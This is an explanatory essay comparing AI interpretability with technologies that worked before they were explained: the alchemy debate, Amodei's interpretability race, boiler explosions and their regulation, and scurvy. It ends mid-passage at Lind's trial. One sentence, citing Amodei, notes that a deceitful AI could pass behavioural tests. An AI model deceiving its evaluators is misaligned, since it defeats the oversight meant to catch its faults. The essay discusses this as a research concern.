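# Will our understanding of AI catch up with its capability? Evidence from technologies that worked before they were explained

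## The question, and what counts as understanding a technology

Engineers and doctors have often relied on a technology for years before anyone could explain why it worked. Steam engines drained mines long before physicists had a theory of heat, and surgeons have operated on anaesthetised patients since 1846 without a settled account of how the drugs act. The same is now true of artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI. The companies that make them can measure what they do but can explain only a small part of how they do it. These systems are moving towards high-stakes use, where a failure can kill, or cause large or irreversible harm. We don't yet know whether anyone will be able to explain them before people trust them in such uses, or what that trust could rest on without an explanation.

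### Alchemy and telescopes

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, accepted a "test of time" award at NIPS, a major machine learning conference. In his speech he said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers were accumulating techniques that worked but that nobody could explain. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It works very well, but in 2017 its users could not explain why.

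Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that in the history of technology, engineering artefacts "have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He said the lens and the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. His explanation was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the demand for theory had already done damage, because researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, largely for lack of mathematical guarantees, even though the networks worked well in practice.

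In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed the field up. But he denied that he had asked for more theory, so LeCun was partly answering a demand that Rahimi had not made. Rahimi thought the problem was teaching, because newcomers could not learn the craft when experts talked about whole models and never about small building blocks. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems". *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up written with his co-winner Ben Recht, asks for controlled experiments of the kind physicists run and treats "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post from early 2018, grants LeCun's point about practice but defends the theorists' habit of starting with easy cases, at least when the aim is to understand the terrain.

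### The race

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was much more worried about the same ignorance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he called it "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He described a race between the growing intelligence of the models and interpretability, which is research that explains a trained AI model by examining its internal workings.

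He put dates on both sides of the race. AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Interpretability, he would "bet strongly", would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, so by some point between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's own goal was closer: that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips might buy democracies one or two years to spend on interpretability. Two years added to 2027 still falls short of 2030, so a good deal hangs on that nearer goal. (In the safety goals that Anthropic had published as of May 2026, interpretability findings appear as one input to broader assessments of how its models behave.)

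Not everyone accepts that the race matters this much. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor called interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He warned of a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand how it works inside. He argued that most technologies are accepted because they perform reliably under real conditions. Amodei's essay offers a partial answer. Watching how a system behaves is a weak test for deceit, rather like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

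LeCun and Amodei are talking about different kinds of ignorance, though they appear to contradict each other. Each of LeCun's pairs matches an artefact with a theory of its whole class, while Amodei complains that nobody can say what is going on inside one particular model. James Watt had no thermodynamics, but he knew what every part of his engine was for, which weakens LeCun's precedents as a reply to Amodei. That still doesn't make "unprecedented" right. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and brain development. None of those is a product that a company sells, but some medicines are, and chemists have often known exactly which molecule they were making without knowing what it did in the body.

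### Why a trained network is hard to explain

A neural network is a very large formula made of simple pieces. Each piece, called a neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

$$a=\phi(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is one further adjustable number, and $a$ is the neuron's activation, which other neurons then take as input. Engineers decide how to connect the neurons, what data to use, and how to score the network's errors. They don't choose the weights. Those start out as random numbers, and training changes them a little at a time, by a rule which in its basic form is

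$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers together, $L$ for the error, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. In words: work out which small change to each number would reduce the error fastest, make that change, and repeat. After enough repetitions the network can summarise a document or recognise a car. What the engineers then have is, in Amodei's phrase, "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and no list saying what any of them is for. In ordinary software a character in a game speaks a line because a programmer put the line there. Amodei compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis and has no say over the individual leaves.

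Calling the result a black box is slightly misleading. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, every activation and every step of training. Neuroscientists have no comparable record of a brain. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle is complexity, because huge quantities of numbers interact in nonlinear ways and the data that shaped them are also hard to characterise. Even with full access to the numbers, it is hard to know which ones belong together.

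Interpretability researchers have made some progress with that. Between 2014 and 2020 they found neurons in image-recognition networks that responded to recognisable things, such as wheels or cars. A feature is a concept that a model represents internally, in one neuron or in a pattern across many. Researchers also traced how some features connect. For example, the car detector responds when wheel detectors are active in the lower part of the picture and other visual signals also indicate a car. A connected set of features that carries out an identifiable computation is called a circuit. In Amodei's example, when a language model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover such computations step by step.

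Most neurons in a language model are harder to interpret, because they respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the model's activations as a few active features at a time. With this method Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of 2024. Amodei, writing before more recent work in the field, thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at about 3 per cent at most.

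### Four things people mean by "understanding"

It helps to keep four kinds of understanding apart, since a technology can have any of them without the others.

An empirical law is a measured regularity that predicts behaviour without explaining what causes it. In 1718 Henry Beighton published a table of the cylinder size a steam pump needed to raise a given quantity of water from a given depth. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2007), in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic growth*, counts such tables as real knowledge that engineers used widely long before the laws of thermodynamics were formulated. Simon and colleagues put the known regularities of neural networks in the same class as the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. But an empirical law gives no reason to expect that it will hold outside the conditions in which it was measured.

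If laws of this kind count as knowledge, the Wright brothers knew a good deal about flight before they built LeCun's example, the airplane, even though they had no finished theory. In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), Mokyr notes that George Cayley had laid out the fundamentals of flight early in the nineteenth century, and that experimenters had tabulated lift and drag for various wing shapes. The Wright brothers worked from published results of this sort and took advice from Octave Chanute, a leading aeronautical engineer. Mokyr also sees a gradual shift since the mid-nineteenth century, with more and more techniques needing a scientific breakthrough before anyone could attempt them. "Almost always" is therefore too strong, at least for recent technology.

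A general theory consists of principles that hold for a whole class of systems, as the laws of thermodynamics do for all heat engines. Simon and colleagues expect one for neural networks and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They want it to serve as the physics of neural networks, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology. It is meant to describe coarse averages and leave out most of the detail. Even if it succeeded completely, we might still be unable to explain why a particular model gave a particular patient the wrong dose.

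That requires a mechanism, meaning a tested account of which parts of a system interact, and how, to produce what it does. The account has to be tested because a feature that becomes active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up might only correlate with the topic and have no effect on the model's output. When Anthropic's researchers artificially turned such a feature up, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is much better evidence that the feature affects the output. One successful intervention of this kind supports one link in a mechanism, and the other links still need to be tested in the same way.

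Finally, there is the explanation of one particular failure. To illustrate how fragile the methods were, Rahimi's speech had included a training run that went wrong after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague then found the cause. The run used Adam, a popular version of the training rule above, which keeps a running average of past squared gradients. A setting called $\beta_2$, here 0.999, controls how slowly that average changes, and at step $t$ the program divides by $1-\beta_2^t$. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so the program divided by zero. *An Addendum to Alchemy* reclassifies the case as a software bug. This explains the failure completely without a theory of why neural networks learn. Two other examples from the speech held up under scrutiny. They showed that changing only the order in which a computer added up numbers could drastically change the result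 of training.

Amodei's goal for 2027 is closest to this kind of understanding. Detecting most of the problems in a model means finding many particular faults, which Anthropic could in principle do while still far from understanding the model's full mechanism.

### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr's explanation of why it matters to understand a technique that already works helped win him half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. He separates prescriptive knowledge, the recipes and designs that tell people how to do something, from propositional knowledge, the facts and regularities of nature that bear on why it works. The propositional knowledge under a technique is its epistemic base, which may be narrow or wide. At its narrowest, people know only that the technique works. Mokyr's example is Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccination of 1796. It saved many people but led to no other vaccines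 until the germ theory of disease, and outbreaks from ignorance and improper use remained common to the end of the nineteenth century.

Mokyr wrote in 1999 that techniques with a narrow base "ran quickly into diminishing returns". In the 2007 lecture he explained that trial and error can produce an invention, but the small improvements that follow become slower and more expensive. People who know why a device works can debug it, adapt it to new conditions and, above all, avoid trying things that won't work. Mokyr thinks the Industrial Revolution as a whole would have stalled on its narrow base. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' prize document *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025) likewise treats scientific explanation as necessary for innovations to follow one another in a self-generating process. The longer background paper, *From stagnation to sustained growth*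 (2025), adds that people can also reject a technique because it lacks an explanation. Ignaz Semmelweis saw deaths among new mothers fall drastically when doctors washed their hands, and his colleagues might have listened sooner if he had been able to show that bacteria were the reason.

Mokyr's larger claim is that propositional and prescriptive knowledge began to feed each other in the eighteenth century. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested this quantitatively by using a language model to compare about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. In the early seventeenth century, works that drew on the other kind of knowledge were no more innovative than others, or were less so. The relationship turned positive around 1740, while borrowings from unrelated fields such as poetry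 and drama showed no such pattern. This is good support for the feedback Mokyr describes, but it is evidence about innovation overall and doesn't establish that any single technique stalls when nobody can explain it.

Neural networks are an awkward case for Mokyr's theory. Simon and colleagues say that practitioners still find their methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily work, yet the networks have kept improving quickly. The knowledge base is probably wider than it looks, because Mokyr counts reliable regularities as part of it, and AI companies already use empirical laws to decide how to allocate computing power, though neural networks may instead be an exception to his rule. Such a base can support rapid improvement without explaining how the product works internally. Mokyr remarks that he could type his paper on a laptop he didn't understand because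 somebody else understood it, but at present nobody understands a trained model in that way.

### What to ask of each history

Five histories offer evidence on how understanding catches up with capability: steam engines, scurvy, general anaesthesia, the Comet airliner, and two algorithms that worked before mathematicians could explain why. This report applies the same four questions to each history, and then to AI.

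1. When were lives first at stake?
2. When did an accepted mechanism arrive, and what brought it?
3. What provided safety before then?
4. What did the mechanism add?

The lag is the time between a technology's first high-stakes use and experts' acceptance of a mechanism that explains it. LeCun's list gives the order of events but omits the lag and what happened to the people who used the technology in the meantime. The lag is measured to acceptance rather than first proposal because a correct idea may circulate for decades before experts believe it.

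Why the explanations came late matters as much as when they came. If researchers mostly had to wait for an instrument that let them observe the relevant parts, then AI researchers start with an advantage, because they can already record every number inside a model. If the delay came from complexity, that access will help them much less. Kapoor's position is strongest where tests and rules made a technology safe long before anyone found its mechanism, and finding it then added little. The best evidence for Amodei's position is cases where a technology passed its tests but people kept dying until somebody worked out what was happening inside it.

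## Steam engines: the theory of heat and the end of boiler explosions

The steam engine is the stock example, used by LeCun among others, of a machine that worked long before anyone understood it. Steam engines had two separate problems that are usually treated as one. They wasted most of their coal, which physicists explained around 1850 with a theory of heat. Their boilers also exploded and killed people, and engineers were still working out why in the early twentieth century, mostly with a quite different kind of knowledge.

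### What Newcomen and Watt already knew

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, began pumping water with a steam engine near Birmingham in 1712. Steam at barely more than atmospheric pressure filled a cylinder under a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine* gives the first cylinder's diameter as 21 inches and the vacuum as about half an atmosphere. That gives a pull of roughly 2,500 pounds on each stroke and, at fourteen strokes a minute, about six horsepower.

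Newcomen's engine depended on atmospheric pressure, which Torricelli and Pascal had established in the seventeenth century. In 1690 Denis Papin published a design for a piston and cylinder that used condensing steam to create a vacuum. Ferguson calls this line of work "an indispensable prerequisite" of the engine. Crawford (2018) writes that the physicist Robert Hooke advised Newcomen in 1703 to drive the piston by vacuum. But Ferguson found nothing in the surviving records about where Newcomen got his ideas, so even the link to Papin is only an inference, though a reasonable one, given how similar the designs are.

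Science's influence on James Watt is better documented, though historians disagree about its size. In 1763, as an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, he took on the repair of a model Newcomen engine. The engine's jet of cold water cooled the whole cylinder on every stroke, and the next charge of steam had to heat it up again. Watt measured how much cold water steam could bring to the boil and was surprised to find that it was about six times the steam's own weight. He asked the chemist Joseph Black, who explained latent heat, the heat that water takes in as it turns to steam without getting any hotter. In 1765 Watt thought of the separate condenser, a second chamber that stays cold while the cylinder stays hot. He patented it in 1769 and had a full-sized engine running in 1775.

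Crawford thinks Black's theory led directly to the condenser. Watt later denied that he had been Black's pupil, though he didn't deny that latent heat mattered to his work. His own account suggests something in between, since he measured the strange quantity before he took it to Black, who explained it. Either way, the engine came before the science only if "the science" means the science of heat engines.

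### Carnot's argument

The theory took so long partly because a steam engine doesn't look like a heat engine. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* points out that an observer saw pressure, moving steam and something like a waterwheel, and that many of the builders had worked on waterwheels. Watt had explained in 1769 why the cylinder should stay hot, but for the first half of the nineteenth century engineers insulated their cylinders or left them bare largely as they pleased.

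In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a young French army engineer, took the comparison between a steam engine and a waterwheel further than anyone else had. In his version, heat falls from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, as water falls through a wheel, and the steam only carries it. In modern terms, his argument goes like this.

1. Heat alone does no work. An engine needs somewhere hot and somewhere colder, and it works by letting heat pass from one to the other.
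2. Whenever heat flows straight from a hot body to a cold one without moving anything, some possible work is lost. The ideal engine therefore never lets that happen. An engine of this kind can also run backwards: if someone drives it, it carries heat from the cold place up to the hot one.
3. Now suppose that somebody builds a better engine, one that gets more work out of the same heat between the same two temperatures. Let it drive the ideal engine backwards. The ideal engine puts all the heat back in the boiler, and there is work left over. The pair would run for ever on nothing.
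4. That is impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one. The limit depends on the two temperatures, and it makes no difference whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else.

Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and that as much of it left the engine as had entered. Almost nobody read the book, and he died in 1832. Émile Clapeyron put the argument into calculus in 1834, but engineers made no practical use of it. Then James Joule's experiments showed that a fixed amount of work always produces the same amount of heat, so heat could not be an indestructible fluid. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) repaired the argument by accepting that some of the heat turns into work and only the rest reaches the condenser. Instead of creating work from nothing, as in Carnot's version, a better-than-ideal engine would then turn heat from the cold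 condenser into work with no other effect. They took it as a law of nature that no machine can do that.

On Thomson's absolute scale of temperature, the heat an ideal engine takes in and the heat it throws away are in the same ratio as the two temperatures. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is therefore

$$\eta_{\max}=1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

where $T_h$ is the temperature of the boiler and $T_c$ that of the condenser. With a boiler at 373 K, the boiling point of water at ordinary pressure, and a condenser at 313 K (40°C), the limit is $1-313/373$, or 16 per cent. The other 84 per cent of the heat goes to the condenser however well anyone builds the engine.

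### What the theory was worth in coal

No early engine came close to 16 per cent. The essay *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* reports that a good marine engine of about 1890 burned one and a half pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, around a fifth of what Watt's engine burned. Ferguson rates Watt's engine as twice as efficient as the best of Newcomen's type. The table below converts these figures to efficiencies, assuming that a kilogram of coal holds about 30 megajoules. The row for Cornwall, where coal was expensive, uses performance figures that mine owners published in the 1840s. All the numbers are rough.

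| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Heat turned into work | Carnot's limit at its steam pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Newcomen type | about 15 lb | 1.3% | 16% |
| Watt | about 7.5 lb | 2.6% | 16–21% |
| Cornish pumping engine, 1840s average | just under 3 lb | 7% | 25% |
| Triple-expansion marine engine, about 1890 | 1.5 lb | 13% | 32% |

By the 1840s, before there was an accepted theory of heat, Cornish engineers had built engines more than twice as efficient as Watt's by raising the steam pressure and improving details. This is some evidence against Mokyr's view that techniques soon run into diminishing returns when people know little about why they work. Engines lost so much heat up chimneys and through cylinder walls that people could find many ways to reduce the waste by trial and error.

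The history of steam engines gives more support to his other point, that knowing why something works saves people from trying what can't. Arthur Woolf, a Cornish engineer, built an engine in which the steam expanded first in a small cylinder and then in a large one. He greatly overestimated how much steam expands, believing that steam at 20 pounds per square inch (psi) would expand to twenty times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere, steam at 30 psi to thirty times, and so on. So he made the small cylinder much too small, and when the engine failed, he searched the pistons for a leak that didn't exist. He got the design to work after years of trial and error, but by then cheaper engines were overtaking it, and he gave it up after 1824.

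Engineers returned to the two-cylinder engine once they had a theory to guide them. Macquorn Rankine, a professor of engineering at Glasgow, explained the new theory to engineers in ordinary English in 1854, and he probably advised the shipbuilder John Elder to surround the cylinders with hot steam. Elder's *Valparaiso* burned 25 per cent less coal than an equivalent single-cylinder ship. In 1866 Alfred Holt, another engineer, launched a steamship for the China trade. A typical ocean steamer then used five pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and could not compete with sailing ships over such distances.

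Holt also had to persuade the Board of Trade that higher pressures were safe at sea. Carnot's limit on efficiency rises with the temperature of the boiler, and boiling water can only get hotter if its pressure rises too. So the theory gave engineers a good reason to raise the pressure, even though that made boilers more dangerous.

### Why boilers burst

Watt kept his steam between 5 and 15 psi and campaigned against higher pressures because he expected explosions. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines without condensers, in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston. Trevithick asked Davies Giddy, a mathematician, how much power he would lose by letting the steam escape into the air. Giddy answered at once that he would lose one atmosphere of pressure, but nobody could have answered a question about the boiler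 as well.

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson writes that engines improved faster than boilers. Engineers learned a great deal about steam in the cylinder but very little about corrosion, the build-up of pressure, or why boilers gave way. They added safety valves, and lead plugs designed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson blames ignorance of what happened inside the boiler and designers' mistaken assumption that operators would be careful. Operators had little training, and their employers could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety valve.

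The worst boiler explosions were on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. High pressure, which Watt had blamed, was not the only cause. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a congressional report from 1832 in which low-pressure boilers had caused more injuries than high-pressure ones.

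After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Historians usually count this as the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to the common belief that it did and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden jump in pressure. When the team injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and the more water they injected the more it fell. This contradicted another popular theory, that the injected water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler.

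These results were sound but spread slowly. The Institute published its report serially in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of long extracts. Meanwhile, the men who ran the boats knew from experience that boilers with too little water tended to explode. They didn't know the reason, which is that the fire overheats and weakens any metal that water doesn't cover.

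Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a separately driven pump, which crews called the "doctor" because it cured the boilers' ills.

### Two laws and a pressure limit

In 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, Congress ordered inspections every six months. It gave the inspectors no criteria and had the boats' owners pay them five dollars a visit. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and Langlois and colleagues found no statistical effect of the law.

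The law of 1852 was much tougher. It set up a federal inspection service and required engineers and pilots to be licensed. It also required a safety valve in a locked case and an adequate supply of water, and it limited working pressure to 110 psi. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure.

The arithmetic behind a pressure limit is simple. Imagine a cylindrical boiler cut in half lengthwise. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter times the length. The metal along the two cut edges has to hold them together. Setting the two forces equal gives the hoop stress, the pull around the shell:

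$$\sigma=\frac{p\,r}{t}$$

Here $p$ is the pressure, $r$ the radius and $t$ the thickness of the plate. A typical boiler on the western rivers was 42 inches across, with wrought-iron plate a quarter of an inch thick. At the legal maximum pressure, the stress is $110\times21/0.25$, or 9,240 psi. Wrought-iron plate tears at roughly 45,000 psi, about 4.9 times that stress, and engineers call this ratio the safety factor. The seams are weaker than the plate, and if a riveted seam keeps 70 per cent of the plate's strength, the factor there is only 3.4. It drops to 2.3 during the annual test.

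A safety factor gives a boiler enough margin to withstand poor iron, some rust and a careless fireman, without anyone having to know which of them is present. But it protects the boiler only if these problems together stay within the margin the designer allowed.

Langlois and colleagues then worked out explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers, which no one had been able to do before.

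| Years | Explosions per million person-miles (yearly average) | Deaths per million person-miles (yearly average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| 1848–52 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 1853–60 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Steamboats had been getting safer for decades before any effective law, but traffic grew so fast that many people still died, about 256 in 1850 alone. The 1852 law seems to have made a large difference. A model that extends the earlier trend predicts about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred.

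Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have mattered more than federal rules, but their data support this only weakly. Explosion rates had already fallen steeply before the Franklin Institute reported, and they found no significant break in 1850, just after the Patent Office's large printing. The hydrostatic test, which they also single out, is a better candidate for what made boilers safer.

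*The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the failure of the Evans safety guard, a "scientific" device that the Treasury introduced on steamboats and that practical engineers fought. The law also failed to prevent the worst disaster, in April 1865, when three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded upstream of Memphis with more than 2,200 people on board. More than 1,500 of them died.

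### The boiler that passed its inspection

The 1852 law covered only steamboats. On land, inspection fell largely to insurers such as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which examined boilers before covering them. Hartford counted 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890. Typical pressures had risen from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi by then, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

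On 20 March 1905, just before eight in the morning, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed with about 200 people inside, and then it burned. Fifty-eight people died and 117 were injured. The insurance company Hartford had inspected and insured the boiler since it was new in 1891, when it passed a water test at 150 psi. The boiler was 72 inches in diameter and its plate was three-eighths of an inch thick, so the test produced a hoop stress of 14,400 psi. An inspector examined it again on 28 December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe. The boiler then stood idle until the day before the explosion.

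The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) attributed the disaster to a crack hidden in a lap joint, where one edge of the plate overlapped the other and rivets held the two together. The fusible plug had not melted, which ruled out low water, the usually suspected cause. A lap-joint crack starts on the surfaces that touch each other, where inspectors can't see it, and it may not leak until it has gone right through the plate. *The Locomotive* was published by the insurer Hartford, which had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors and men from other insurers also testified at the inquest that it was. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, but he held whoever had devised that type of boiler morally responsible.

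Engineers already knew that these cracks occurred. Years before, *American Machinist* had described one in a plate cut from a working boiler that its users believed was in good condition. But engineers lacked a calculation of the stress that caused the cracks. *Lap Joint Explosions*, an investigation of two burst boilers in Australia, supplied much of that calculation. Because the plates overlap, the shell isn't quite round at the joint, and the pull on one plate is slightly out of line with the pull on the other. Pressure therefore bends the metal beside the rivets as well as stretching it. When the pressure drops, the metal bends back, and years of this repeated bending can make a crack grow.

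One of the two boilers drove a steam tram near Burwood, in Sydney, and killed two drivers when it exploded. Calculated "in the ordinary way", its stress at 130 psi was 10,000 psi. That left a safety factor of six, which would have satisfied the rules of Lloyd's and the Board of Trade. But the calculation left out bending at the riveted lap joint. *Lap Joint Explosions* cites the only calculation of bending stress its investigators could find in books on machine design, a short treatment by a Professor Goodman, who thought this stress was at least as great as the direct one. If he was right, the true safety factor at the surface of the plate was three or less. The load also came and went each time the boiler was fired up and cooled. Tests showed nothing wrong with the steel. The paper concludes that nobody should build boilers with riveted lap joints, and it warns against testing old boilers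 at high pressure because that could make a crack worse.

The lap-joint failures were explained roughly a century after high-pressure steam began killing people, and the cure was a change of design. In a butt joint the plates meet edge to edge under covering straps, so the pull stays in line. The next disaster, the subject of the document collection *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (2012), ended the remaining confidence in the lap joint in Massachusetts, and the state then adopted rules for boilers. ASME's first national code, the 1914 edition, ran to 114 pages. It required butt joints on larger shells and a safety factor of five. Some manufacturers fought it, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company.

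*Pressure vessel safety*, a later history of the code, credits codes and standards with making catastrophic failures rare. That is very likely right, but comparable counts from before and after are hard to find. The 2,087 "incidents" that the National Board, an American inspection body, recorded in North America in 1996 include many kinds of minor malfunctions, so they aren't comparable with the 170 explosions of 1880.

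### How much of this was thermodynamics?

The theory of heat did very little to make boilers safe. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The gap is too large to be explained by the explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, which killed 58 people that year, or by America's population, which was about twice Britain's. Engineers in both countries had the same thermodynamics. Leveson attributes the difference to standards of manufacture and operation that Britain had begun to enforce in the late nineteenth century.

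The remedies for steamboat explosions didn't need the theory of heat either. A pump that runs while the boat is docked, a readable gauge, a locked valve and a cold-water test required only experience and simple mechanics. The Franklin Institute studied the physics of steam, but it finished in 1836, well before Clausius and Thomson's work. For the lap joint, engineers needed to know how metal bends and cracks, which has nothing to do with the theory of heat.

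Thermodynamics explained why a burst boiler is so destructive. Water at 100 psi is at about 170°C. When the shell opens, the pressure drops and the water is suddenly 70 degrees above its boiling point, so about an eighth of it turns to steam almost at once and expands more than a thousandfold. *Steam*, a boilermaker's handbook from the late nineteenth century, cites the engineer Robert Thurston's estimates of this stored energy to show that the violence could be explained without "mysterious causes". This ruled out some bad theories, but nobody could use it to tell which boiler was about to burst.

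### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote her history as a warning to programmers. In 1992 engineers were starting to use computers to control dangerous machinery, and she thought software was at roughly the same stage as boilers in the early nineteenth century. Computer hardware had advanced quickly, as engines had, but the methods for writing reliable programs lagged behind, and few people had tested whether they worked.

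Her best parallel to the safety valves and lead plugs is a method then used in critical systems, including most computerised airliners. Separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the system used the majority result. The idea came from hardware, where parts wear out at random. If each of three versions independently fails once in a thousand runs, at least two fail together about three times in a million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. If the failures coincide completely, the three versions are no better than one. Experiments had already cast doubt on whether versions fail independently, but aircraft makers were using the method anyway.

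She also described the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses in seven accidents before the company put hardware safety devices back.

Watt had tried to stop high-pressure steam but only delayed it a little in Britain. Leveson preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high-voltage current too dangerous but set about designing safety devices for it. For software, this meant keeping critical programs small enough to check, rather than keeping computers away from dangerous machinery. Ontario Hydro's shutdown system for a nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code, and its engineers could verify it by formal methods as well as by testing. The system planned for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and mixed control with shutdown,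 and she thought nobody could verify it that way. She also wanted engineers to keep hardware backups and to test by experiment whether programming methods prevented errors. She was wary of standards that prescribed a particular method, since nobody had yet shown which methods worked.

She also argued that safe high-pressure engines "required a deeper scientific foundation". Brockton supports this claim, because fourteen years of inspection could not find a crack that engineers would have prevented by design if they had understood the joint better. The steamboats support it much less. Their explosion rate fell by about 95 per cent between the late 1820s and the 1850s, while most of the people running them still did not correctly understand why boilers burst.

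## Scurvy: a cure that was lost because nobody knew why it worked

Like the steamboat crews, the Royal Navy made a common cause of death rare without understanding it. Scurvy almost vanished from British warships after 1795, when the Navy began to issue lemon juice. Eighty years later, scurvy crippled a British expedition whose men had been drinking the Navy's juice all winter. By then the juice came from a different fruit and did little to prevent the disease.

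People get scurvy when their food contains no vitamin C, which the body needs to make collagen, the protein that holds its tissues together. Their gums rot, their knees weaken, blood leaks under the skin, and they eventually die. Fresh fruit, vegetables and meat contain the vitamin, but the salt meat and biscuit eaten on long voyages don't. On one ship of Lord Anson's squadron, which set out to sail round the world in 1740, scurvy killed at least 380 of 510 men, according to Ulrich Tröhler's history for the James Lind Library, a website on the testing of treatments. Some of the totals in circulation are far too high. The claim that scurvy killed a million British seamen in the eighteenth century would mean about twice as many deaths as there were people in the Navy, according to the naval historian N. A. M. Rodger, cited in the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?*.

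### Lind's twelve sailors

Sailors knew that citrus fruit helped against scurvy long before James Lind, the Scottish naval surgeon who usually gets the credit. Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986) records that Vasco da Gama sent a man ashore for oranges in 1498. Harriette Chick, in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953), describes four English ships that sailed for the East in 1600. Scurvy killed 105 men on three of them. The crew of the fourth drank lemon juice every day, stayed well, and did all the unloading because the other crews could not.

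What Lind added was a comparison. Lind, in *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, a chapter of his 1753 treatise, described how he took twelve sick men aboard HMS *Salisbury* on 20 May 1747. He chose cases as alike as he could find, housed the men together and fed them the same meals. Then he gave each pair a different treatment:

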